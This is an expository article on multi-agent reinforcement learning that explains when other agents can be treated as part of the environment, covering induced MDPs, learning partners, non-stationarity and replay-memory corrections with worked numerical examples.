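# Treating other agents as part of the environment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

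## Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with several agents in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse, self-driving cars in traffic, or trading programs on an exchange. Each agent can keep track of the others as agents, or it can treat their behavior as part of the environment. A warehouse robot that does the latter may learn that an aisle is usually blocked at noon without learning that another robot is blocking it.

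Treating other agents as part of the environment lets an engineer use algorithms and theorems built for a single agent, and researchers have done this since at least the early 1990s. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the other agents are doing. Stating the exact condition requires terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a distribution over starting states. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and enters the next state. Its policy π(a | s) gives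 the probability of each action in each state.

The running example is a Mars rover that must bring samples back to base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, where it has an equal chance of reaching the base (reward +10) and ending up at the bottom of a cliff (−10). Or it can take a longer route past two sites. Each leg between sites takes a day (−1), and the rover may get stuck on the way (−3), with probability 0.1 on the first leg and 0.2 on the second. If it gets past both sites, it reaches the base and receives +10.

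Which route is better depends on how much the rover should care about later rewards. The usual objective is the expected discounted return, the expectation of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read γ as a weight on the future, or read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops after any given step (the rover's battery dies, say). With γ = 0.95 the long route is worth about 4.1 and the slope is worth 0. With γ = 0.5 the long route falls just below zero, and the rover should take its chances with the cliff. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem, and changing it to make learning easier means solving a different problem.

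A value function records such numbers for every state. V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-values satisfy a recursive equation, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An agent that has these values can act optimally without looking further ahead, by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Every MDP therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, which is not true of every game.

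The agent normally knows neither T nor R. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analyzed in 1992, gets around this by keeping a table with one entry per state and action, and by correcting one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the table entry. While learning, the agent mostly takes the action that currently looks best, but it occasionally takes a random one to keep gathering evidence about the others.

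Q-learning converges to the optimal values in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and if the learning rates for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k at the k-th visit to a pair satisfies the condition on learning rates. A constant rate does not, but practitioners commonly use one because the agent learns faster.

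Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with parameters θ, typically a neural network, and the algorithm moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), a survey of the theory, gives that direction as the expected value of Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), so actions with higher returns have more weight in the update. The algorithm has to estimate Q, and an actor-critic method learns it alongside the policy. The critic estimates values, and the method uses those estimates to update the actor, which is the policy.

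Besides conditions on exploration and learning rates, the standard convergence proofs assume that the environment has the Markov property and is stationary. The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. Stationarity means that the transition and reward probabilities do not change over time. The slope must be as dangerous on the rover's thousandth trip as on its first, and the danger must not depend on the route the rover took to reach it. A table needs both properties because each entry holds a single number. If the true value changes over time or depends on something outside the state, no single number is correct for that entry.

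Albrecht and colleagues point out that some drift occurs even with one agent, because the Q-learning update computes its new estimate from other entries in the same table, which are also changing. But T and R stay fixed, and the proofs depend on this.

### Several agents

With more than one agent the usual model is the stochastic game. Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Littman used it for reinforcement learning in 1994 under the name Markov game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) writes it as a tuple of five elements,

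(N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ})

with N agents, a state space S, an action set Aᵢ for each agent i, a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) and a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′) for each agent. Other presentations add the discount factor or the distribution over starting states. The list (a₁, …, a_N) is the joint action. Both the next state and everybody's reward depend on it, and because the agents usually move at the same moment, none of them can wait to see what the others do.

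The Markov property still holds here if one conditions on the joint action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out several special cases of the model. With one agent it is an MDP, with one state it is a repeated game, and with identical rewards it is the multi-agent MDP that Boutilier described in 1996.

What agents can learn depends heavily on how their reward functions relate. In a shared-reward game, every agent receives the same reward, so the agents form a team. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so when there are two agents, as in chess, one agent's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. The same task can often take more than one of these forms. For example, in level-based foraging, a test problem, agents walk around a grid and pick up items. The game is shared-reward if the designer rewards every agent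 whenever anyone collects an item, and general-sum if the designer rewards only the agents that collected it.

In many applications, an agent sees only part of the state or sees it through noise. The model is then a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent receives its own observations. One observation may not be enough to choose a good action, so an agent's policy in general depends on its whole history of observations.

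A good policy is harder to define in a game than in an MDP, because a policy's return depends on what the other agents do. A best response is a policy that maximizes an agent's return given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The best-known illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two agents either cooperates or defects. Each cell below gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

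| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −5 from cooperating and −3 from defecting. Defection is agent 1's best response either way, and the same is true for agent 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the agents play once. Both would be better off if they both cooperated and got −1 each. The definition of an equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone.

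A game can have more than one equilibrium, even when the agents have identical interests. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each agent flips a fair coin, and both receive an average reward of only 5. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing all three moves with equal probability. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action cannot play this equilibrium, although the same behavior works well in an MDP.

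Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues describe convergence to an equilibrium as the standard goal of multi-agent learning. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a critical survey of the early work, object that an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do before play reaches it, or which equilibrium to aim for when there are several. They prefer to ask how a given agent should best learn when the other agents come from some fixed class. On that view, the designer's problem is the familiar one of building an effective agent for an environment, in this case one that contains other agents.

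### Independent learners and joint-action learners

The most direct way to bring Q-learning into a stochastic game is to give each agent its own table over its own actions:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ]

This is the single-agent update with subscripts added. An agent that learns this way is called an independent learner. Tan studied independent learners in 1993. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier contrasted them with joint-action learners, which observe the other agents' actions and keep a separate entry Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) for every joint action.

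Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how the extra entries help. Suppose an agent plays rock twice, beating scissors once (+1) and losing to paper once (−1). The independent learner has a single entry for rock, which averages the two results to 0. The joint-action learner stores them separately, as +1 for rock against scissors and −1 for rock against paper. If the opponent later plays paper more often, the independent learner correctly lowers its value for rock, but only after further losses. The joint-action learner already has a value for rock against paper, so it only needs to update its estimate of how often the opponent plays paper.

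Joint-action values alone do not tell an agent what to do, because it controls only one part of the joint action and must choose before seeing the rest. It also needs an expectation of what the other agents will do. Claus and Boutilier's agents estimate the probability of an opponent's action as the frequency with which the opponent has chosen it so far. Each agent weights its joint-action values by these probabilities and chooses whichever of its own actions has the highest expected value. Other joint-action methods use an assumption instead of an estimate. Littman's algorithm for zero-sum games, for example, assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply.

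The case for independent learning is largely practical, since any single-agent algorithm can be used by running one copy per agent, with no new code. This approach is still common. For example, the agents in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) are actor-critic learners that each update independently.

An independent learner also needs no information about the other agents, including their actions, their rewards, or even how many there are. This matters when such information is private. Traders on an exchange, for example, see prices but not one another's orders. Shoham and colleagues describe how entrants in the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between automated trading programs, dealt with the complexity of such markets. The teams considered their rivals when writing their programs, but the programs computed no equilibria and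 mostly just predicted prices, which they treated as unaffected by their own trading.

Learning values for joint actions also requires much larger tables. With 7 agents and 6 actions each, independent learners need 6 entries each per state, or 42 in total. A single table over joint actions needs 6⁷ = 279,936 entries per state, and if the agents have different rewards, each agent needs its own table. Filling each entry also takes experience.

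Albrecht and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with only two agents. The agents foraged for two items on an 11-by-11 grid. Either agent could collect one of the items alone, but the other required both agents at once. The experiment compared a pair of independent Q-learners with a central Q-learner, a single controller that chose actions for both agents from a table of joint actions. In every state, each independent learner had 6 actions to explore, while the controller had 36. Averaged over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster, especially at collecting the first item. Both methods eventually learned the best possible joint policy, which collects both items in 13 steps. However, a cooperative task with two agents is an easy test, and the two methods may not reach the same result on other tasks.

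The saving is also smaller than the figure of 42 suggests, because that figure counts entries per state, and the number of states usually grows with the number of agents too. If the state includes every agent's position, each new agent multiplies the number of states. Independent learners that observe the full state avoid the growth in joint actions but not the growth in states.

Independent learning also faces objections in principle. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks ways of coping with other agents by sophistication, from ignoring them to reasoning about their reasoning. It places basic independent learning at the bottom because the method treats changes in the other agents' behavior as random noise. Shoham and colleagues are blunter, writing that the learner must "pretend that the environment is passive", and they find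 the method unmotivated for two reasons. Its Q-values leave out the other agents' actions, although the rewards depend on them. It also values the next state by the agent's own best action there, although the return from that action depends partly on what the other agents do. Neither objection applies if the other agents' policies never change, because their actions then average out into constant probabilities and the learner faces an ordinary MDP.

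## How fixed agents become part of the environment

Suppose every agent but one follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The remaining agent, called the focal agent, then faces an ordinary single-agent problem called the induced MDP. Deriving this MDP requires two sums, both of which depend on assumptions about the other agents that may not hold.

### Averaging over the other agents' actions

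The focal agent i is in state s and takes action aᵢ. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions that everyone else takes at that step. If each other agent j plays aⱼ with probability πⱼ(aⱼ | s), and they all choose independently, the probability of the combination is the product

π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) = Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The others choose without seeing aᵢ, so this probability is the same whatever the focal agent does. Once all the actions are known, the game's own transition function gives the probability of the next state s′. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the others play a₋ᵢ and the next state is s′. Summing over everything the others might have played leaves a transition function for the focal agent alone:

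Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The expected reward is a similar sum, taken over both a₋ᵢ and s′:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′)

The states, the focal agent's actions and the discount factor are the same as in the game. For each s and aᵢ, the new transition probabilities sum to 1 because they are weighted averages of probabilities that sum to 1. They depend only on s and aᵢ, and they don't change over time because T and the other agents' policies are fixed. The resulting decision process therefore has the Markov property and is stationary.

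Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat used a team game small enough to work by hand. Two agents each play 0 or 1 at every step and share all rewards. In state 0, the game moves to state 1 if both play 1 and otherwise stays in state 0. In state 1, every joint action leads back to state 0, and the agents receive a reward of 1 if both play 1. All other rewards are 0. If the partner plays 1 with probability p in both states, the focal agent's induced MDP is as follows.

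| State | Focal agent plays | Next state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All that remains of the partner is the number p.

### The same trajectories and the same expected return

The induced MDP is exact for partners of this kind. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves this for any focal policy that depends only on the history of states and the agent's own actions. Each sequence of states and own actions has the same probability in the game as in the induced MDP, and the expected return is the same in both. This is because the probability of a trajectory in the game is a product, with one factor for each choice and each transition. The focal agent's factors do not involve the others' actions, so one can sum over those actions separately at each step, and each sum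 is Tᵢ.

The averaged reward R̄ᵢ may not preserve the spread of returns. In state 1 with p = 0.5, an agent that plays 1 receives a reward of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, while R̄ᵢ is always 0.5. An agent that cares about risk would need the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average.

Results for single MDPs now apply. An optimal policy of the induced MDP is a best response to the other agents, and Q-learning converges to the MDP's optimal values under the usual conditions. Since every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, there is always a deterministic best response to fixed partners, as *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out. This holds even in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the equilibrium requires randomizing. Against an opponent that plays each move with equal probability, always playing rock does as well as any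 other policy. A set of policies is an equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in the MDP that the others induce, and *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) uses this test in its proofs.

In the two-state game, playing 1 is optimal whenever p is above 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of always playing 1 satisfy

V(0) = 0.9 [ p V(1) + (1 − p) V(0) ]

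V(1) = p + 0.9 V(0)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

V(0) = 0.9p² / (0.1 + 0.09p)

State 0 is worth 4.74 with a partner that always plays 1, and 1.55 with a partner that plays 1 half of the time. The second value is less than half the first because the partner has to play 1 twice for each reward, once to reach state 1 and once to collect the reward.

Researchers also deliberately use the induced MDP to compute best responses. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method for approximating equilibria in large games, keeps a growing set of policies for each agent. In each round, it computes a mixture over each agent's set, trains a best response for each agent to the other agents' mixtures, and adds the new policy to that agent's set. Each agent trains in its own induced MDP, which requires a separate run with all the other agents simulated. *Sample-Efficient Policy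 Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the amount of simulation needed by recording one batch of play among all the agents and estimating every agent's induced MDP from it. The weakness is that the data contain little about what follows actions that an agent's current mixture rarely includes. In the paper's tests on Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, adding targeted exploration to the data collection gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of games played.

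### Partners with memory

If a partner's behavior depends on earlier events, its action probabilities are not a function of s alone, so the sum for Tᵢ is not well defined. Adding whatever the partner remembers to the state solves this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses the example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The state is the partner's next move, which is the focal agent's last one, so the induced MDP has two states.

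With a discount factor of 0.6, the optimal policy is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and to cooperate when the partner is about to defect. Alternating this way is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. With a discount factor of 0.8, constant cooperation is best and is worth 15, compared with 13.9 for alternating and 9 for constant defection.

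An agent that leaves its partner's memory out of its state can learn a poor policy against tit-for-tat. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent explores by choosing moves at random with equal probability. Its Q-table has only one state, with one entry for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit-for-tat copies the random moves, so it cooperates half of the time regardless of the agent's current move. Defecting then earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Both entries include the same estimate of future reward, and they settle at 15 for defecting and 13.5 for cooperating. An agent that acts on these values defects every time and earns a discounted total of 9, while cooperating every time would earn 15.

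Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if the other agents' policies depend on the last K steps, the focal agent faces an exact MDP whose states combine the current game state with those K steps. The focal agent then has a deterministic best response that uses K steps of memory. When the other agents have memories of different lengths, K is the longest. The number of possible histories grows quickly with K. In a repeated game with two agents and 6 actions each, there are 36 joint actions per step and 46,656 possible three-step histories. Tracking the partner's memory directly requires far fewer states if one knows how it works. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs a single bit.

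Freezing a partner's parameters is not always enough to give a valid MDP over the current state, because a neural network with recurrent memory still responds to earlier events. Zhu and Lin observe that even a strategy that "learns" is a single fixed mapping from histories to actions. If the state is the entire history, a learning partner therefore also gives a valid MDP. However, no state then occurs twice in the same run, so a table of values would be useless.

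The focal agent must also be able to observe what the partner remembers. For example, a warehouse robot may leave an aisle whenever its battery runs low, and the other robots may be unable to see its charge. The induced problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the single-agent case of the partially observable stochastic game. Malenfant notes that adding the partner's hidden memory to the state gives a correct model, but the agent may not be able to observe that state. The agent then has to act on its own history, or on probabilities it infers from that history for the hidden part of the state.

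### Partners of unknown type

An agent may also face a fixed, memoryless partner without knowing which of several policies the partner follows. Suppose that half of all partners in the two-state game always play 1 and the other half always play 0. Always playing 1 is worth 4.74 to the agent with the first kind of partner and 0 with the second, for an average of 2.37. The induced MDP with p = 0.5, the frequency of 1 across partners, gives a value of only 1.55. A reward requires the partner to play 1 twice, and this MDP treats the partner's actions in the two states as independent, although a partner that plays 1 in state 0 is certain to play it again in state 1.

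Zhu and Lin prove that the two values can differ in general, and that finding a best response to such a mixture of types amounts to solving a POMDP, which is computationally hard. They also prove that the values are equal when the game has only one state and the types have no memory. However, the focal agent in that proof also ignores history, and an agent that uses history can do better. For example, suppose the matching game from the previous section, which gives a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, is repeated with a discount factor of 0.9. The partner either always plays A or always plays B, with equal probability. If the partner instead flipped a coin at every step, every policy would have an expected return of 50. Against the actual partner, the agent can guess once and then copy the partner's first move forever, which gives an expected return of 95.

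This problem arises in PSRO because each opponent draws one policy from its mixture and keeps it for the whole game. Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge that this formally gives a POMDP, but they recover an MDP using Kuhn's theorem. Under this theorem, a player that remembers everything it has seen and done can replace a random choice among whole policies with random choices of individual actions, without changing the probability of any outcome. In the matching game, the replacement policy picks its first move by a coin flip and then repeats it. This policy depends on history, so the induced MDP is exact only if the state contains the relevant history, and Bighashdel and colleagues assume that it does.

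### Partners whose choices are correlated with the agent's

The derivation assumed that the partner's action probabilities do not depend on the focal agent's choice, and Zhu and Lin state this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails if, for example, both agents in the matching game see the same coin flip before each move and play A on heads and B on tails. They match every time and earn 10, but the partner plays A half the time, so an induced MDP built from that frequency gives an expected reward of 5 for either action. Adding the coin flip to the state fixes the problem if the agent can see the flip.

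*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) distinguishes a best response, which ignores any randomness the agent shares with the others, from a "strategy modification", which changes the agent's policy but still uses that randomness. The best strategy modification is always worth at least as much as a best response. In the coin example, the best strategy modification earns 10 per step and a best response earns 5.

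Other kinds of dependence are less of a problem. If the partners coordinate only among themselves, the sum remains correct as long as it uses their joint probabilities. For example, if two robots always arrive at a heavy box together and are there half of the time, the chance of finding both is 1/2, but multiplying their separate probabilities would give 1/4. A partner may also see the focal agent's action before choosing its own. Its probabilities then depend on s and aᵢ, which an MDP allows.

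An MDP cannot represent a partner that responds to the focal agent's policy as a whole. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) discusses programs that read each other's source code before they act. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such a program might cooperate only if the other program is equivalent to itself. With the rewards from the previous section, two identical programs of this kind cooperate and get −1 each. An induced MDP that holds the partner's cooperation fixed would assign a reward of 0 to switching to defection. But an agent that switches is running a different program, so the partner also defects and the agent gets −3. Responding to another agent's program is no longer purely theoretical, since Lin and colleagues had a language model read an opponent's program and write one in response. If the partner is a copy of the agent, its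 action can depend on the agent's policy in a similar way even if neither reads the other's code.

### A best response to one partner

In the induced MDP, the agent cannot distinguish a partner that plays action 1 half of the time from a machine that works half of the time. For this reason, Zhu and Lin describe the other agents' policies as "stationary noise". While the partner stays the same, the agent can still act optimally, because it needs only Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ to do so. Replacing the partner causes a problem because the agent has no record of which parts of its experience depended on the old one.

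*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) emphasizes that in general no policy is optimal regardless of what the other agents do. In the matching game, always playing A is the best response to a partner that always plays A, but the worst possible policy with one that always plays B. In the two-state game, by contrast, playing 1 is a best response for every p above 0. Even there, the same policy returns 4.74 with one partner and 1.55 with another, so a fall in an agent's return does not mean that the agent has become worse.

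A high return can be misleading in the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a zero-sum example in which a policy earns 6.71 against one opponent, about 2 more than any policy could guarantee against an opponent that replies optimally. To find out how good the policy is by itself, one has to hold it fixed instead, solve the opponent's induced MDP, and measure the policy's return against the resulting best response.

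The more a partner's policy changes, the more the focal agent's environment can change. For each state, Malenfant takes half the sum of the absolute changes in the partner's action probabilities, and D is the largest of these values. For any state and focal action, the absolute changes in the transition probabilities then add up to at most 2D, and the expected reward changes by at most 2D times the largest possible reward. In the two-state game, going from p = 1 to p = 0.5 gives D = 0.5, and the transition probabilities for playing 1 in state 0 change by a total of 1, which equals the bound of 2D.

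A small change in the partner's policy thus changes the induced MDP only slightly, but it can still reverse the best response. If the partner in the matching game goes from playing A 51% of the time to 49%, the best response switches from A to B, although an agent that stays with A loses an average of only 0.2 reward per step.

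## What changes when the other agents learn

When a partner learns, its policy changes, and so does the focal agent's induced MDP. Lin and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms then no longer apply. Researchers usually call this problem non-stationarity, but the term covers two different failures. The transition and reward probabilities can drift with time, or they can depend on what the focal agent did earlier. A learning partner can cause both at once, and a remedy for drift may not address the dependence on the agent's past actions.

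### Drift and dependence on past actions

Suppose the partner in the two-state game plays 1 with a probability that falls by 0.01 every thousand steps, on a preset schedule. The focal agent's chance of reaching state 1 then depends on the step number, but not on anything the agent did earlier. The process is no longer stationary, but adding the step number to the state makes it an MDP again.

An agent can also cope with slow drift by forgetting old estimates. With a learning rate of 1/k on the kth visit, each entry in a Q-table is a plain average of all the estimates so far. After a thousand visits with one partner policy and a thousand with another, estimates from the old policy still have half the weight. With a constant rate of 0.1, everything more than 50 visits old has a combined weight of about 0.5%. The constant rate violates the condition for convergence in a fixed MDP, but it lets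 the table follow a partner that changes slowly. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites more elaborate approaches, including learning rules that work on several timescales and methods for adapting quickly to sudden changes in a teammate's policy.

Suppose instead that the partner becomes less likely to play 1 each time the focal agent plays 0. Two runs can then reach the same state at the same step but differ in the focal agent's chance of reaching state 1, because the agent chose different actions earlier. The Markov property therefore fails, even if the state includes the step number.

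*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of work on agents that never stop learning, classifies environments as stationary, passive, active or hybrid, according to what drives the change in them. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines passive non-stationarity as change that occurs regardless of the agent's actions, and active non-stationarity as change that the agent may affect. Active non-stationarity can arise even with a single agent. If actions take effect only after a delay, an agent that ignores the actions it has already chosen faces dynamics that seem to change with its own recent behavior. The cause is the same with a learning partner, since the state again omits something that the agent's past actions have altered.

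The distinction between passive and reactive change matters when a designer uses data collected by one policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Suppose the records show a partner playing action 1 less often over time while the focal agent was exploring heavily. If the change was passive, meaning it didn't depend on what the focal agent did, every policy would have faced the same decline. If the partner was reacting to the exploration, a policy that always plays 1 might have faced no decline.

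*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) handles the active case with importance sampling, which reweights recorded data according to how likely the new policy was to produce it. The method reweights once to estimate what the new policy would have earned in an episode and again to estimate how it would have changed the next episode. Under passive change, the second reweighting is unnecessary. Neither reweighting has any effect if the evaluated policy also collected the data, because the trend in the data already includes any change that policy causes.

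### When the agent's own history matters

Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat showed in 2011 when a partner's learning breaks the Markov property. Their theorem concerns one agent's local process, the sequence of states and of its own actions. This process is not Markov if two conditions hold:

- Two histories that can both actually occur end in the same state s, and some other agent's policy in s differs between them.
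- The difference changes the next-state probabilities for at least one of the first agent's actions.

If h and h′ are the two histories, the second condition requires that for some action aᵢ and next state s′,

Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≠ Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h′) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the other agents' actions. The current state and action are the same on both sides, but the probability of s′ differs. Laurent and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient but only conjecture that they are necessary, so a designer whose game does not meet them has no proof that the local process is Markov.

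The second condition excludes changes in a partner's policy that don't affect transitions. In state 1 of the two-state game, every joint action leads back to state 0, so changes in agent 2's policy there can't affect agent 1's transitions from that state. They can still affect agent 1's reward, which depends on both agents' actions.

Suppose agent 2 is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, and its table already holds the optimal values. In state 0, its entry is 4.74 for playing 1 and 0.9 × 4.74, or 4.27, for playing 0, which only wastes a step. Agent 2 always takes the action with the higher value, so it plays 1.

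If agent 1 also plays optimally for two steps, the game moves from state 0 to state 1 and back. The outcomes match agent 2's table exactly, and its entry for playing 1 in state 0 stays at 4.74. If agent 1 instead explores by playing 0 twice, the game stays in state 0 and agent 2 receives nothing for playing 1. Working from the rounded 4.74, its entry falls as follows:

4.74 + 0.6 (0.9 × 4.74 − 4.74) = 4.46

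4.46 + 0.6 (0.9 × 4.46 − 4.46) = 4.19

Playing 1 is now worth less to agent 2 than the 4.27 it gets for playing 0, so agent 2 switches to 0. Both histories end in state 0 after two steps, but if agent 1 now plays 1, it reaches state 1 with probability 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. Drift cannot explain the difference, because the step number is the same.

Agent 1's updates lower the value of the correct action, playing 1, even though exploration caused the failure. Suppose agent 1's table starts with the same values and learning rate as agent 2's. Each exploratory step gives a new estimate of 0.9 × 4.74 for playing 0, which equals the existing entry, so the entry does not change. When agent 1 then plays 1 and agent 2 does not, agent 1's entry for playing 1 falls from 4.74 to 4.46.

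Agent 2's lapse is short in this example. After it plays 0 once, its entry for that action falls from 4.27 to 4.01, below the 4.19 for action 1, so it returns to playing 1. A lower learning rate would make such lapses rarer. With a rate of 0.06, agent 2 switches only after 18 failures in a row instead of 2. But when it does switch, agent 1's chance of reaching state 1 still drops from 1 to 0 in a single update.

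Adding agent 2's table to the state would restore the Markov property, and in this game the table has only four entries. But agent 1 usually cannot see those entries, and they can take far too many values for a Q-table to cover. It is more practical for each agent to hold its policy fixed for many steps, collect data, and only then update. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) describes this as the usual procedure in research on independent learners. The induced MDP is exact during each stretch, but what an agent does in one stretch still affects which MDP it faces in the next. A stricter version of this approach has the agents take turns to learn.

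### Why stored experience goes stale

In a table updated with a constant learning rate, the influence of an old partner gradually fades. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and normally uses a replay memory, which slows this fading. The agent stores its transitions (s, a, r, s′) in the memory and trains the network on random batches from it. Replay uses each transition many times and breaks up the correlation between consecutive ones.

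In a fixed MDP, an old transition stays valid even after the agent's policy changes, because the probability of s′ given s and a does not depend on that policy. When the other agents are also learning, that probability depends on the policies they had when the agent stored the transition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats replay as more dangerous with several learners than with one.

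The two-state game illustrates the size of the error. Suppose the partner used to play 1 with probability 0.9 and now does so with probability 0.5, and that half of the memory comes from each period. The network then learns as if its partner played 1 with probability 0.7. Always playing 1 from state 0 was worth 4.03 with the old partner and is worth 1.55 with the new one, but the mixed data give 2.71, which is wrong for both partners.

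Early multi-agent work mostly avoided the problem of outdated experience. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one project that turned replay off and another that kept only recent transitions. A third approach stores all the agents' experience of an episode together and trains them on the same stretch of it at the same time, so that their data at least match. In team games, lenient learners handle outdated evidence by ignoring some of the low rewards they receive early in training.

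### Importance weights and fingerprints

In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues object that short replay memories waste data and that training without replay may be unstable. They propose two fixes that keep the full memory.

One of them uses importance weights. During training in a simulator, the designer controls every agent and knows all their policies. The focal agent can therefore store, with each transition, the probability that the partners would act as they did. When it replays the transition, it multiplies the squared error of its value estimate by

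w = (probability of the partners' actions now) / (probability at the time of storage)

For example, suppose the memory holds 100 old transitions from when the partner played 1 with probability 0.9. The partner played 1 in 90 of them and 0 in the other 10. It now plays each action with probability 0.5, so each of the 90 transitions gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each group then has a total weight of 50, which matches the partner's current equal probabilities.

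The correction is right on average but noisy, since 10 transitions now count as much as the other 90. More partners add noise because the weight is a product over all of them. Foerster and colleagues took a root of the weights, with the degree of the root depending on the number of agents, and kept the results between 0.01 and 2. Such limits reduce the noise but bring back some of the error. In the example, a cap of 2 reduces the total weight of the 10 rare transitions from 50 to 20, and the partner then appears to play 1 about 71% of the time. If agents see only part of the state, the weights are approximate even without a cap, because the partners' actions depend on histories that depend on everyone's policies.

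The alternative is to label old experience. If the Q-function took the partners' policies as an additional input, it would no longer have to change whenever they did. This idea comes from hyper-Q learning (Tesauro, 2003). A partner's policy may be a network with far too many weights to use as an input. But the transitions in memory come only from the sequence of policies that the partners went through during training, so the agent needs only enough information to locate each transition in that sequence. Foerster and colleagues call this information a fingerprint, and they used two numbers, the training iteration and the current exploration rate.

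They tested both fixes on three-against-three and five-against-five marine battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the area around it, while the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy and attacked constantly. The team earned reward for damaging the enemy and for the health it had left at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 1.0 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. They ran every setting with both a feed-forward network, which uses only the current observation, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory through the episode.

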